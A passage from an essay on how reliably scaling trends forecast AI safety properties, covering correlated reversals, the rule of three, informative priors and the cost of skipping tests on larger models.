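| How the properties fall | Chance of at least one reversal | Average number of reversals when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 51% | 1.4 |
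| In 10 groups of three | 21% | 3.3 |
| In 6 groups of five | 13% | 5.3 |
| All together | 2.4% | 30 |

The expected number of reversals is 0.71 in every row. Positive correlation makes a bad outcome less likely but more severe. This may be worse for a developer whose safeguards back each other up, because refusals, monitoring and resistance to manipulation can't compensate for one another if they all weaken at the same model size.

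Correlation can also raise the chance of at least one reversal. That chance would be highest, at 30 × 2.4% or about 71%, if no two reversals could happen together, perhaps because improving one behaviour tends to harm another.

### A property that has never fallen

A developer might set the general rate aside and point to the property's own record. If a property has passed n independent tests without a reversal, the largest rate still compatible with that record at the 95% level solves

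(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large n the answer is close to 3/n, so the method is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). A surgeon with 30 trouble-free operations can't rule out a complication rate of 10%.

Each step from one model size to the next counts as a test here:

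| Steps without a fall | 95% upper limit on the chance of a fall per step | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | Too few steps to use it |
| 10 | 26% | Too few steps to use it |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A family with five sizes provides only four steps, so even if the score rises at every step, the true rate of reversal could still be one in two. Showing that the rate is below 2.4% would take about 125 steps without a fall, far more than any family has. Steps that share a model also aren't fully independent. A forecaster could combine steps from many properties or families, but would again have to argue that they are similar enough to combine.

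These upper limits are deliberately pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using them out of caution may backfire when they feed into further calculations. If 30 properties each have 30 steps without a reversal, adding up their separate limits of 3/30 allows for an average of three reversals at the next step, although the 900 earlier steps produced none. If the properties share one rate, its limit is 3/900, and the total is 0.1.

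The paper recommends starting from an explicit estimate based on all the available information. One simple way is to treat earlier knowledge as imaginary observations. A forecaster who starts with one fall in 42 steps and then sees four rises would estimate 1/46, or 2.2%. Another, who thinks of the property as a typical behaviour test, might start with four falls in ten and end up at 4/14, or 29%. The disagreement comes almost entirely from the choice of reference class, and four more observations barely affect it.

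With better measurements, researchers can learn more from a test with no failures. In Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, researchers used small sets of queries, such as 900, to forecast a model's risk of giving dangerous information over much larger sets, such as 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. By comparison, under the rule of three, 900 queries without a failure are compatible with as many as 300 failures in 90,000. But the forecasts are for more queries to the same model, so they don't show what a larger model would do.

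### What a wrong forecast costs

Whether a 2.4% risk is acceptable depends on the cost of being wrong. Say that a test of the larger model would reveal any reversal and costs c, while relying on a trend that has reversed costs L. On average, skipping the test is cheaper only if

pL < c.

At 2.4%, this holds as long as the loss is less than about 42 times the cost of the test. With a test that costs $100,000:

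| Use of the trend | Loss if it has reversed | Expected loss without a test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a training recipe | $1 million | $24,000 | Rely on the trend |
| Releasing a model without a safeguard | $1 billion | $24 million | Test |

Reducing the reversal rate to 0.1% would still leave the second expected loss at $1 million, so the developer should still test. Planning decisions also recur often enough for errors to average out. A developer who relies on trends for 100 planning decisions can recover from two or three bad ones, but after a single catastrophic failure there may be no later successes to offset it.

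Averages are especially weak evidence about such failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, notes that a model can improve smoothly on average and still fail catastrophically in rare safety-critical cases. If such cases are one item in a thousand and their failure rate rises from 1% to 10%, the overall score drops by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The work recommends combining scaling predictions with stress tests and task-specific evaluation.

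A property can also improve without becoming good enough. If each new model fails half as often per request but people use it ten times as much, the number of failures grows fivefold. This is close to Barak's complaint that alignment is improving too slowly, and it would apply even if no score ever fell.

Developers can use imperfect trends if they add a safety margin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites errors of up to 20 percentage points when researchers forecast average scores on BIG-bench and MMLU over a tenfold increase in compute. A developer who needs safeguards in place by the time a score reaches 60% could start preparing when the forecast reaches 40%. Less predictable abilities need wider margins, and DeepMind's researchers accept that adequate protection would be too expensive if abilities were unpredictable enough.

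Lourie and colleagues write that "one must establish predictable scaling for the given task before relying on it." They call scaling laws invaluable for decisions about training, but want each team to plot its own data and check how well the curve fits. One of their examples shows that even these lower-stakes decisions can go wrong. They compared models trained on C4 and on RedPajama by plotting scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question-answering, against loss. RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4 text, and C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

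Researchers hope better methods will make forecasts of benchmark scores routine, much as training neural networks became reliable after years of difficulty. Until then, a team that changes its training data or the format of a test has to check the trend again.
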